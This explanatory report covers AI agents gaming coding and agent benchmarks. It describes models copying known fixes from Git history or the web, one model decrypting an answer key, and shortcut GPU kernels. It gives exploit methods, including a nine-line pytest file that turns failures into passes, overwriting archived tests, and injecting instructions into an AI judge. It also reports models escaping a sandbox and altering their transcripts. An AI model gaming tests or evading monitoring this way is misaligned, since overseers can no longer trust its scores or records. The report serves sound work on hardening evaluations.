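That repair helps only evaluators who download the new environments. The developer IQuestLab reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified for its open model IQuest-Coder-V1, half a point above the 80.9% that OpenAI gave as the best result in February 2026. aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* attributes the score to outdated environments in which the model could read future changes. IQuestLab repeated the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%. The difference of 5.2 points is nearly twice what a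 developer would gain on average by choosing the best of ten equally good submissions at that level. (A reported issue with the same model also led the researchers behind *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) to build a patch that rewrites SWE-bench's test results.)

The leak can distort training as well as testing. At the AI company Poolside, a model in training gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over one weekend and reached about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks did not rise similarly. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin trace the gain to fixes that the model had found in the history. They found the same leak in Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, and a smaller one in SWE-bench Multilingual. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that all four agent benchmarks the company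 used could be hacked through the history or web search. Poolside removed the history, produced its reported scores in the repaired environments and offered the repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers.

Evaluators can keep agents from finding answers in the Git history in two ways. Naman Jain of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, deletes the whole history before the agent starts and restores it for grading. The software company Superconductor removes only the changes made after the task's starting point. This is closer to real work, since engineers often consult earlier changes. But it's easier to get wrong, because Git can keep references to later changes in several places.

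Agents also find answers in ordinary files. CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution to a task from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, in a readable configuration file. On SWE-bench Pro, the model GLM-5.2 opened local answer files on 103 tasks, and *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports that this number fell to zero after evaluators added controls. A leftover program can also prompt an agent to search for the answer. In a task based on a 2019 bug in the data tool jq, the environment contained a newer copy of jq, built after the bug was fixed. The agent could not reproduce the bug, concluded that somebody had already solved it, and went looking for the solution.

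### Looking up the fix online

Besides the repaired library, an agent with an internet connection can find the original code change on GitHub or a copy of the benchmark with its answers. In CAISI's tests on Cybench, GPT-5 and o3 found walkthroughs competitors had posted after the original contests and copied the secret strings that count as solutions. This was rare, at 0.3% of the Cybench logs by NIST's lower-bound count.

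Newer models retrieve known fixes far more often. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI model to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewer saw the task and the full transcript, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful runs the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out. The agent found the fix on the web in 57% of runs and in the stored history in 9%.

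Jain then reran the benchmark with the history deleted and internet access limited to a list of sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

An agent that copies a fix may also be able to write one itself. If 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes were retrieved, those made up about 55% of all tasks, and legitimate successes made up about 32%. The agent would have scored about 32% in the restricted environment if it couldn't repair any of the bugs whose fixes it had copied. It scored 73%, so it could apparently repair about three quarters of those bugs without copying, though some of the repairs may have come from memory, which the restrictions don't affect. Reading transcripts and counting only honest passes would therefore have badly understated this agent's ability.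 A second run with the answers out of reach gives a better estimate.

The leak changed rankings too. Jain tested 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. Four of them show the range:

| Model (effort setting) | Normal access | Restricted access | Rank among 18, normal → restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 → 1 |
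| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 → 18 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 11 → 13 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 → 8 |

Cursor had little to gain from publishing a result that puts its own model last, which makes the comparison more believable. Some of each drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. The gaps also depend on the prompt, since agents tried to find the fix more often when Jain told them to keep working without stopping.

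### Finding answers to benchmark questions

Agents that search the web to answer questions can find the benchmark itself online. The evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up answers this way. When it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance dropped by about 15%, according to NIST. NIST doesn't specify whether that figure covers all questions or only those whose answers the models had found. If it covers only those, the overall score would have dropped much less.

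Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tracked the search agent Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. They distinguished three events: the search returning a link to a site known for hosting benchmarks or exam questions, the agent opening a page with the question's text or context, and the agent opening a page with both the question and the answer. The agent opened a page with both for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a widely copied exam set, but for only about 1% in the newer MedXpertQA. Google's Gemini Deep Research also visited pages with both for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another exam set, MedQA.

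Finding leaked answers helped the agent less than one might expect, because it would probably have got most of those questions right anyway. On MedMCQA, it was right 97.5% of the time when it had found the answer without first seeing the question's context elsewhere, and 84.4% of the time when it had seen only a suspicious link.

Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no suspicious link appeared (20.8%). The estimate is shaky because the agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149, and the questions that produced suspicious links may have been easier. On MedQA, the same subtraction gives a negative number.

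BrowseComp poses a harder problem for evaluators because it asks for obscure facts that an agent has to find on the live web. Its answer key is encrypted, but according to the OECD incident database entry *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Anthropic's model noticed that it was being tested, worked out which benchmark it was and decrypted the key. Encryption stops web crawlers from collecting readable answers for training data, but it does little against an agent that can write programs if the means of decryption are public so that researchers can run the test.

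The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists 11 questions for which a group of Opus 4.6 agents working together had reached answers by unintended routes. Anthropic blocked the pages that had leaked the answers and reran the questions. The agents still got eight right, and the score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 questions for the smaller Sonnet 4.6, which got five right on the rerun. Blocking pages only stops leaks that someone has already found, and Anthropic had to correct both models' published scores because its first detection system had missed some.

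### Solutions supplied by the scaffold

An agent can also start work with the answer already in hand, because its scaffold put it there. Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of tasks that agents carry out at a command line, found three such cases on its leaderboard:

- OB-1, from the company OpenBlock, carried encrypted solutions inside its own program file. The organisers removed it, and the company apologised publicly.
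- Pilot, from QuantFlow, copied each task's folder of tests into the environment before the agent began. QuantFlow called this an accident of how it had adapted its internal testing code. The organisers removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit.
- ForgeCode begins each task by writing a file of instructions for itself. In several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put that in the file. The organisers changed the scores of those runs to zero.

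Terminal-Bench has separate rules for cheating by the submitter and cheating by the model. It removes the whole entry if the submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about specific tasks. If the model exploits a loophole, usually by finding a solution online, only that run loses its score. ForgeCode's runs fell under the second, lighter rule, although the scaffold's design kept the looked-up solution permanently in the agent's instructions.

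Submitters must now publish the transcript of every passing run, and an AI judge reads them all. That should catch a test folder that appears before the agent starts work or a solution copied from a website. Solutions hidden inside a program file are harder to spot, since the transcript may show only a correct answer reached with little work. Running the same scaffold on tasks its developer has never seen would expose them.

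### Private test sets

A private test set provides such tasks. Nobody can train on them, store their answers in a scaffold or find a copy online, as long as they stay private. Angulo and colleagues argue that this closes only one of five routes by which answers leak. Their other four are easiest to see in examples:

- A private genetics benchmark draws its questions from published case reports, and the model has read the reports.
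- A question asks the model to predict which gene causes a disease, but the discovery came before the end of the model's training, so the model only has to recall it.
- A new word problem follows such a familiar pattern that the model can answer it without the intended reasoning, and fails when someone changes the names or numbers.
- The agent finds the answer during the test.

The third example suggests a check that evaluators can run without access to the training data. They can reword the questions, change details that shouldn't matter, and compare the scores. For the last example, good benchmark design isn't enough, because whether the benchmark leaks answers in a given run depends on what the evaluator lets the agent reach.

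A serious drawback of private benchmarks is that outsiders can't read the tasks, which is how they found many of the faults in SWE-bench and its successors. They have to trust the benchmark's owner, which may also be selling one of the models under test. Private tasks are also expensive. For GDPVal, a benchmark of professional work, OpenAI has experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, and calls the approach "resource-intensive".

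Readers of published scores seldom learn which of these routes are closed. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders review system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Among 38 documents, 5% fully described their controls against test items in the training data. In 21 of the documents, the agents or models could have obtained answers during the test, and one of those 21 fully described its controls against that. None covered all five routes. The coders often disagreed about which documents belonged in the group of 21, so the one-in-21 count is rough.

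### Newly written tasks

Another way to keep answers out of training data is to use tasks created after the model was trained. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated system that keeps collecting new repair tasks from GitHub. AI Productivity reported one ranking on these tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, they score 80.8% and 80.6%.

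The gap of 15 to 18 points may not be an effect of memorisation, because the tasks are different and the new ones may just be harder. The new set is also small. Its published percentages for five attempts fit a set of about 57 tasks, so the three-point difference between the two models amounts to fewer than two tasks. When a benchmark is constantly renewed, each batch is small and scores from different batches aren't directly comparable.

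Fresh tasks from public projects also don't stop an agent with internet access from looking up the fix during the test. OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write new tasks specifically for testing models. Such tasks have no public fix to look up, and they should also have clearer descriptions and fairer tests.

Avoiding tasks taken directly from public code doesn't keep solutions off the web for long. Terminal-Bench 2.0 avoids such tasks, yet Adams and colleagues saw agents searching online for solutions. One task asks for the moves in a video of someone racing through the text adventure Zork, and an agent running on GPT-5.4 looked for them on a speedrunning website. Terminal-Bench has since moved to regular releases with new and repaired tasks. Before adding a task to version 3.0, the makers test it with both ordinary agents and a "cheating agent", and experts check that the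 tests match the instructions.

### Blocked internet access

Cutting an agent's internet connection stops it from looking anything up, and Jain's results suggest that this removes a large part of the score inflation on public repair tasks. But some tasks need the connection: the Zork task requires a YouTube video, BrowseComp tests web browsing, and many coding tasks need to download supporting software. Offline tests also differ from real work, since programmers routinely search the web and their agents will too.

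Blocking individual sites is a compromise that leaves other routes to the answers open. When Adams and colleagues tried to block GitHub, they found that the harness needed it to set up agents and grade their work. They also didn't want to stop agents from reading the code of other libraries, a normal part of programming. With GitHub blocked, agents tried web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, where programmers download finished libraries. Registries are a particular problem because they also hold the repaired versions. Jain's restricted environment still allowed access to registries, so the 73.0% for Opus 4.8 Max may be slightly too high.

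Telling agents not to cheat takes little effort. Adams and colleagues added a sentence to the SWE-bench Pro prompts that forbade copying solutions from the web or the project's history. The model they tested, which was particularly prone to such copying, did it less often but didn't stop. They argue that an explicit rule also lets evaluators fairly give zero to an agent that breaks it. Angulo and colleagues don't count instructions as a control, because they think a test's validity shouldn't depend on whether the system being tested obeys.

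It is also hard to define when using outside material counts as cheating. On a Terminal-Bench task about rendering images, an agent found a small program on its author's website that solved a similar problem, and used it as inspiration. Adams and colleagues decline to call that cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is a skill of good engineers.

Even a network barrier can fail. In July 2026, AI models broke out of their isolated environment and into other organisations' systems during a test of hacking ability with safety settings deliberately relaxed. Angulo and colleagues report a dispute over the purpose. OpenAI, which ran the test, first said the models had reached an answer key, while an independent investigation concluded that they had targeted the scoring system. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it weakens the usual fallback of reading the transcripts,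 because the models had altered those too. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the barrier separately, with records that don't depend on the agent's transcript.

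## Passing a weak grader without doing the task

An agent that never finds the answer can still pass if the grader checks too little. A grader compares only part of the agent's work, such as a sentence, a database or a program's output, with what the benchmark's makers expected, so wrong work passes if that part matches. The wrong work is often an honest mistake that the tests missed, but it raises the score as much as a deliberate shortcut would.

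### State checks and text matching

τ-bench tests whether an agent can serve customers while following a company's rules. A customer of an airline or a shop makes a request, and the agent looks up records and changes them where the rules allow. The grader makes up to two comparisons. A state check compares the final database with the one that correct handling would leave. On some tasks, a text match also looks for required words or numbers in the agent's replies.

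The state check doesn't test why the database ended up as it did, which matters when the agent should refuse. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see whether the ticket is refundable, and decline if it isn't. Declining leaves the database unchanged, but so does ending the conversation at once. Because the task has no required text, an agent that does this passes without having read the booking or the rules.

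Zhu and colleagues found several such flaws while applying their checklist. They report that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks work this way. A null agent therefore scores 38% on the airline set, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. An agent's chance of passing a task on every attempt normally falls as the number of attempts grows, but the null agent's stays at 38%.

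A null agent, which does nothing, can outscore a working agent because the working agent can make a change it should have refused. Evaluators can't correct the working agent's score by subtracting 38 points, because an agent that reads the rules and declines for the right reason earns the same credit as the null agent. The GPT-4o agent's 35% may therefore include many sound refusals or few. Zhu and colleagues write that the flaw overestimates performance by 38%, which is true of the null agent but only an upper limit for other agents.

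The text match is also flawed because it looks for the required text anywhere in the replies and ignores what surrounds it. On 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the required text comes word for word from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database always includes it. An agent that did this scored 40% on the airline set and 9.6% on the retail set, which is the null agent's score plus the points from these tasks. Some required texts are as short as "4", which an agent could easily produce by accident.

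WebArena's text matching has the same weakness, since it accepts a right answer buried in irrelevant content from a web page. Some of its tasks have no answer, and the AI model that judges them accepts an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's matching and judging errors overstate performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

State checks can also miss damage. τ-bench compares the whole database, but OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, checks only the parts of the system that the task was meant to change. An agent could complete an OSWorld task, delete an unrelated file and still pass.

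### Unit tests that cover too little

A unit test runs one part of a program on chosen inputs and checks the result, so it gives no information about other inputs. SWE-bench uses tests that developers wrote to confirm their own fixes to the original bugs. Those developers had no reason to anticipate every wrong fix that someone else might write.

One task comes from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent must make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The test removes x and y from the same rows. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that drops the missing values from each list separately and raises an error if the lists then differ in length. The lengths always match in the test, so the patch passes, but the function still fails if a row has a y value and no x value.

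*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds tests to catch such patches. GPT-4o reads the bug report and the code, decides where new tests belong and writes them. The system then runs the new tests on both the official fix and the agent's patch. If the results differ, two of the researchers check whether the original tests were too weak. Writing the tests costs about $1.60 per task.

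New tests, run on the patches behind the December 2024 leaderboards, exposed gaps in the original tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which 93 software developers had helped to screen, and for 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, another subset. On the affected tasks, 15.7% of the patches that had passed in Verified and 28.4% of those in Lite were wrong.

Along with the weak tests, a faulty log reader in the harness caused errors. It searched the test log for text patterns and misread results that ran over more than one line. On one task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Correcting the log reader exposed 79 wrong patches in Verified and 64 in Lite.

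With both corrections, Yu and colleagues counted 169 wrong patches that had passed in Verified and 176 in Lite. The new tests caught 92 of the 169, and the researchers found the other 77 only after correcting the log reader.

The corrections changed 11 of 45 positions on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of 44 on the Lite leaderboard. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. Seven of Amazon's passing patches and three of devlo's were wrong, which left both agents at 53.6%. The other leading agents also lost only about a point each, so positions changed mainly because the scores were close. The standard error was about 2.2 points, so many of these positions were uncertain even before the corrections.

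The true number of wrong patches is probably higher. The method works only on tasks with at least one passing patch, which ruled out about 18% of the tasks in Verified and 25% in Lite. It also relied on a single model to write the tests.

### Random inputs and the AI CUDA Engineer

Some graders generate random inputs and compare the agent's program with a trusted one. KernelBench does this for GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. In each of its 250 tasks, the agent gets a calculation written with PyTorch, a machine learning library, and has to write a faster version. The grader checks that both versions give matching outputs on five random inputs, and it also times them (*KernelBench*, 2025). The inputs contain different numbers each time, but they always have the same shape (how many numbers there are and how they are arranged).

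Random inputs can still be too narrow. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *KernelBench-Verified* that the standard test draws only numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output is identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checks whether the input has the shape used in the test and, if so, returns it unchanged. This kernel passed with a recorded speedup of 374 times.

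On some other tasks, no random input would expose a kernel that skips the calculation. One task averages the outputs of softmax, a function whose n outputs always add up to 1, so the average is always 1/n. A kernel that returns this constant is right every time.

To measure how many wrong kernels pass, Zhu and colleagues sampled three kernels for each task on KernelBench's simplest level. They had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws and write tests to expose them, then checked the tests by hand. When they ran the tests on a large published collection of kernels, the share of correct ones was about 31 percentage points lower than KernelBench had reported. One wrong kernel could read memory it had never filled with data.

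The collection came from the AI CUDA Engineer, a system from the Japanese startup Sakana AI. It generates many kernels, keeps the fast ones that pass, and recombines them over several rounds. This selects for good kernels, but also for any that exploit a gap in the grader. The 31-point figure may therefore be too high for models that write each kernel only once.

Sakana announced the system in February 2025 and claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that the system had sometimes avoided the correctness check. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the grader, which ran the reference version first and left its results in the graphics chip's memory, where the agent's kernel could read them.

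By 24 February, Sakana had confirmed that its system had found a "memory exploit". In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), the company apologised to readers, said it had strengthened its harness and promised to revise its results.

A September 2025 follow-up by Lange, Sun and colleagues, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, reports an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times after excluding flawed tasks. It lists more than 80 flawed tasks, most of them flawed because the PyTorch version did unnecessary work.

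At least one large speedup on those tasks came from a more efficient calculation rather than a trick. The task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which only requires scaling each row, but the PyTorch version does it inefficiently. A kernel that scales the rows directly ran 51 times faster and was correct. Another kernel ran 124 times faster because its task applies softmax to a single number. The result is always 1, and the kernel hard-codes that value. Both speedups resulted from flaws in the tasks, but only the first kernel did the calculation it was credited with.

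Zhang and colleagues found a similar mixture in 2026. Under the standard procedure, GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. Turning on a common hardware setting that makes PyTorch faster and adding hidden inputs to the grader lowered the average to 0.88, slower than PyTorch. On the middle level, the setting alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. On the simplest level, where shortcuts are easiest, the hidden inputs alone lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17.

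The hidden inputs are the original numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Negative numbers expose the ReLU shortcut. Zhang and colleagues kept the input shape fixed because the shortcut switches to a correct kernel for unfamiliar shapes. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) generated a wider range of inputs, suited to each operation, to catch kernels that work only in the tested case. These tests caught all 9 kernels with planted errors and rejected none of the 15 correct ones. The two methods catch different faults, so a grader could use both.

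### AI models as judges

When an answer can take many forms, a benchmark may have an AI model judge it against a reference answer or a list of criteria. The judge can handle different wordings, which a text match can't, but it can also overlook a plain error. One WebArena question asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge accepted the answer.

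Zhu and colleagues criticise WebArena for using this judge without checking its accuracy, although in their own assessment table they credit WebArena with measuring it. A judge that is accurate overall can still be unreliable on certain kinds of questions, such as those that require adding up times.

Judges can also be inconsistent. On LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of how well agents use software tools, a model both writes the criteria and applies them. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that randomness in both steps makes the verdicts unstable.

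Lange and colleagues measured how well AI judges could spot faulty kernels by reading the code. The judges were right 82% of the time about compilation errors, 80% about memory errors and 73% about numerical errors. The researchers tested each judge on a balanced set of 30 kernels, where guessing would score about 50%. They used the judges only to choose which kernels to run, so a faulty kernel that got past the judges still had to produce correct outputs in real tests.

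A judge can also look for shortcuts in work that has passed the tests. Zhang and colleagues had two models read 453 kernels that had passed the hidden tests and beaten PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six. The researchers found that four were real shortcuts and two were legitimate optimisations. There may be other shortcuts that both models missed.

GSO, a benchmark of how well models can speed up real software, now uses a judge in this way. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that up to 30% of a model's attempts gamed the benchmark while passing the correctness tests.

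### Graders that reject correct work

Graders can also fail agents that did the task correctly, which lowers scores. OSWorld's Chrome tasks use live websites, and many of its checks look for a particular element in a page's code. Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that changes to the websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks. They estimate that this lowered the Chrome score of the agent UI-TARS by 28 percentage points. But the 13 broken tasks make up only 28% of the total, so the estimate implies that UI-TARS would have passed all of them.

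A wrong reference answer has the same effect. In a task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a customer asks the agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two that remain cost $402 and $306. The agent made all the right changes and reported $708, but the grader required the text "1628", a total that includes reservations the customer wanted to cancel. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* reports that the agent failed the task for this reason alone.

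In other cases the reference answer is correct but isn't the only correct one. One task in BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, is to return details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one. The grader compares the agent's results with the reference query's, so it rejects the agent if the two queries handle the tie differently.

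Evaluators can find such errors by reading the transcripts of failed runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a procedure for τ-bench's airline tasks in which an AI model reads the transcript, the airline's rules and the answer key. The model labels a failure as a benchmark error only if the agent followed the rules, the agent reasonably satisfied the customer, and a fault in the task best explains the failure. The procedure covers only failed runs, so it can't find incorrect work that passed.

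### Why stricter grading can trade one error for another

Suppose an agent does a share c of the tasks correctly. Let r be the share of correct work that the grader rejects, and f the share of wrong work that it accepts. The pass rate is then

P = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)f.

A stricter grader lowers f, but it often raises r. The table compares agent A, which does 70% of the tasks correctly, with agent B, which does 50%, assuming the grader makes the same errors with both.

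| Grader | Wrong work accepted, f | Correct work rejected, r | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 20% | 0% | 76% | 60% |
| Strict | 0% | 20% | 56% | 40% |
| More accurate | 5% | 5% | 68% | 50% |

Switching from the lax grader to the strict one lowers both scores by 20 points and leaves A's lead at 16 points, though the true difference is 20. In general, a grader multiplies the true difference between two agents by 1 − r − f, where r and f are its two error rates. The measured lead grows only when the sum of these rates falls.

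Strict graders reject some correct work because correct work varies more than benchmark makers can foresee. τ-bench could stop null agents from passing by requiring a set phrase in every refusal, but then an agent that declined in other words would fail. Zhang and colleagues faced the same choice with kernels. Programmers often tailor a kernel to one known input shape to make it faster, and a grader that tried other shapes would fail such kernels. Zhang and colleagues don't vary the shape, so they avoid those rejections but miss kernels that were supposed to work for other shapes and don't.

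Sarkar's results suggest that more accurate graders are possible, though the test was small, with only 24 kernels, 9 of them faulty. Such graders usually take more work. Yu and colleagues, for example, needed people to decide whether a patch that behaved differently from the official fix was wrong.

When a test checks for something the instructions don't mention, benchmark makers can change either the test or the instructions. The AI company Z.ai found 11 such tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and rewrote the instructions to state what the tests check. For version 2.1, Terminal-Bench's makers more often changed the test to accept any correct solution. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) explains that stating the grader's expectations gives the agent part of the solution. Changing the test keeps the task as hard as intended, but the makers then have to make sure the looser test doesn't accept incorrect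 solutions.

### Which benchmarks have been repaired

*τ²-Bench* (2025) describes recording what ability each task was meant to test, running every task in simulation and refining the instructions, but the $708 case shows that errors remained. *J-tau* (2026) presents a Japanese version with airline, retail and telecom tasks, and separates the effects of two kinds of repair. Correcting the scoring showed that the original had inflated some models' scores. Correcting invalid tasks raised strong models' scores on those tasks, because no model could have passed all of them before. The same benchmark can therefore overstate some models' ability and understate that of others.

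SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI suggested as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, turned out to have faulty tests too. Terminal-Bench 2.1 revises 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, 16 of them because the instructions didn't match the tests. The figures for WebArena and OSWorld are for the versions that Zhu and colleagues examined in 2025 and may not apply to later ones.

KernelBench has several successors. Lange and colleagues built robust-kbench, which tests each kernel on several input configurations and starting states. Zhang and colleagues' version adds the hidden inputs and the faster PyTorch setting. KernelBench's developers repaired many tasks and made the calculations larger, so that start-up time no longer dominates the measurements. They also added an option to test a wider range of random inputs, but it is off by default.

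*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, warns that new exploits appear whenever known ones are fixed, and recommends inspecting any high-scoring kernel. It also suggests checking whether a kernel runs faster than the hardware allows, a test that doesn't depend on the inputs. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision in the example, so the calculation needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel finishes sooner, it has skipped some of the work or the timing is wrong.

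## Changing the evaluator's verdict

An accurate grader can still give a false score if the agent can change the grader or the result it reports. The trust boundary separates what the agent can change from what the grader relies on. A file, program or record breaks this boundary if the agent can write to it and the grader later relies on it, because the agent can use it to set its own score.

Changing the verdict can distort a score far more than a weak test can. A weak test passes an agent on only some of the tasks it hasn't solved, but an agent that can write its own results can score 100% without solving any.

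CVE-Bench asks agents to attack a server through a known software vulnerability, and gives them a copy of the server's code to study. CAISI found several models editing this copy, apparently to make the attack easier. The edits had no effect, because the grader monitors a separate server that runs the original code.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested attacks on the evaluation of three machine learning tasks: predicting credit risk, recognising objects in small images and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The agent could edit a folder that held the training program, the data and the scoring program. A scripted attacker tried both to change the score calculation and to read the test data during training. It made 120 runs under each of four policies with each of two language models.

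| Policy | Changing the score calculation | Reading the test data |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Always worked | Always worked |
| Score calculated with an untouched outside copy | Never worked | Always worked |
| Test data blocked during training | Always worked | Never worked |
| Both protections | Never worked | Never worked |

The outside copy was certain to defeat tampering because the harness ignored the result from the agent's own copy. The more useful finding is that neither protection replaces the other, so an evaluator who secures the scoring program still has to keep the answers away from the agent. The two protections together added about 2% to the median running time for an agent that made no edits, but calculating the score outside added 25% to 31% for agents that were free to edit.

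### How one file passes SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified restores its test files before grading, so the edits that CAISI saw had no effect. But the harness doesn't remove files that the agent has added to the project. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, describes how an agent can pass the benchmark by adding such a file.

Many Python projects run their tests with a program called pytest. When pytest starts, it automatically loads a configuration file from the project's main folder if it finds one there. Such a file can also change how pytest reports results. The researchers wrote one, nine lines long, that turns every result into a pass. It works as follows:

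1. The agent includes the file in its patch and leaves the bug alone.
2. The harness applies the patch and restores the original tests, but keeps the new file.
3. Pytest loads the file, runs the tests and records every failure as a pass.
4. The grader reads the log and marks the task as solved.

This requires two flaws. The tests share an environment with the agent's code, so the file can affect them, and the grader accepts the log from that environment as a true record. Running the tests in a fresh copy of the environment would not prevent this, because the patch would add the file there too. A benchmark of software repair has to run the agent's code, so its designers need to stop that code from altering the reported results or check them another way.

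The paper's detailed results list all 500 tasks as passed, but its main text gives the figure as "almost all". Some projects, such as Django, report their tests in a different format, which may explain the difference.

### The test archive in SWE-Lancer

SWE-Lancer evaluates agents on real freelance programming jobs. Experts checked its tests, which simulate a user's whole workflow and are therefore harder to pass with a superficial fix. The tests were stored in a password-protected archive, but the agent could reach the archive.

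The password kept the tests secret, but Zhu and colleagues found that it does not prevent an agent from listing the files in the archive or overwriting them. An agent can replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without completing a single job, regardless of the work the experts put into the tests.

### Eight classes of flaw

The Berkeley researchers reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and looked for the security flaw behind each. They sorted these flaws into eight classes, which form the basis of their Agent-Eval Checklist for benchmark designers.

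| Flaw class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment. | In SkillsBench, a test of coding skills, the agent fully controls the environment where the tests later run, so it can replace the program that runs them. |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers. | The public code of NetArena, a benchmark of network management, includes 5,000 questions with their answers. |
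| Remote code execution | The evaluator runs text from the agent as a program. | AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks, runs some answers to database questions as code, so an answer can reprogram the grader. |
| Prompt injection | An AI judge treats the agent's answer as instructions. | WebArena inserts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it starts and ends, so the answer can tell the judge to pass it. |
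| Weak string matching | The grader accepts any answer that contains the right text. | On many WebArena tasks that ask for a number, an answer that lists every number from 0 to 999 passes. |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader skips a necessary check. | Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and on these the grader passes any agent whose last action is to declare failure, even if it never tried. |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader believes a record that the agent could have written. | FrontierSWE, a set of very long programming tasks, takes the score from a file in a folder that the agent can write to. |
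| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require. | AgentBench's database grader runs with control over the host computer, so code hidden in an answer could take over the whole machine. |

Shipping answers with a benchmark is a form of solution contamination, while weak answer matching and gaps in the grading logic let agents game the grader. Agents can tamper with the evaluator mainly when it isn't isolated from them, runs code they control, or trusts output they can alter. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, but they make the other flaws easier to exploit.

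The classes overlap. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* uses the SWE-bench configuration file as its example of isolation failure, but elsewhere names trusted output as that benchmark's main flaw. Counts of flaws by class are therefore approximate.

Isolating the agent from the grader isn't enough on its own to protect the scores. In OSWorld, the agent works inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the grader runs outside it. But for one task, the grader read a setting from the virtual machine and ran its value as code. An agent that put commands in that setting could take control of the grader and overwrite the scores of all the remaining tasks.

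### How BenchJack audits a benchmark

Checking a benchmark for these flaws by hand is slow, and a reviewer has to start again whenever the benchmark changes. The researchers therefore built BenchJack, which guides a coding agent, in their case Anthropic's Claude Code, through an audit.

BenchJack first maps the evaluation. It lists every task and finds the program that starts a run, the code that calculates the scores, and the places where the agent's output enters the grader.

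It then scans the code for each of the eight classes of flaw and reports whether the flaw is present, absent or uncertain, citing the relevant lines. It also records each flaw's severity and the tasks affected. Standard code scanners speed up the search for simple patterns, such as a grader that runs text as a program. They are much less useful for logic errors, which the coding agent has to find by reading the code.

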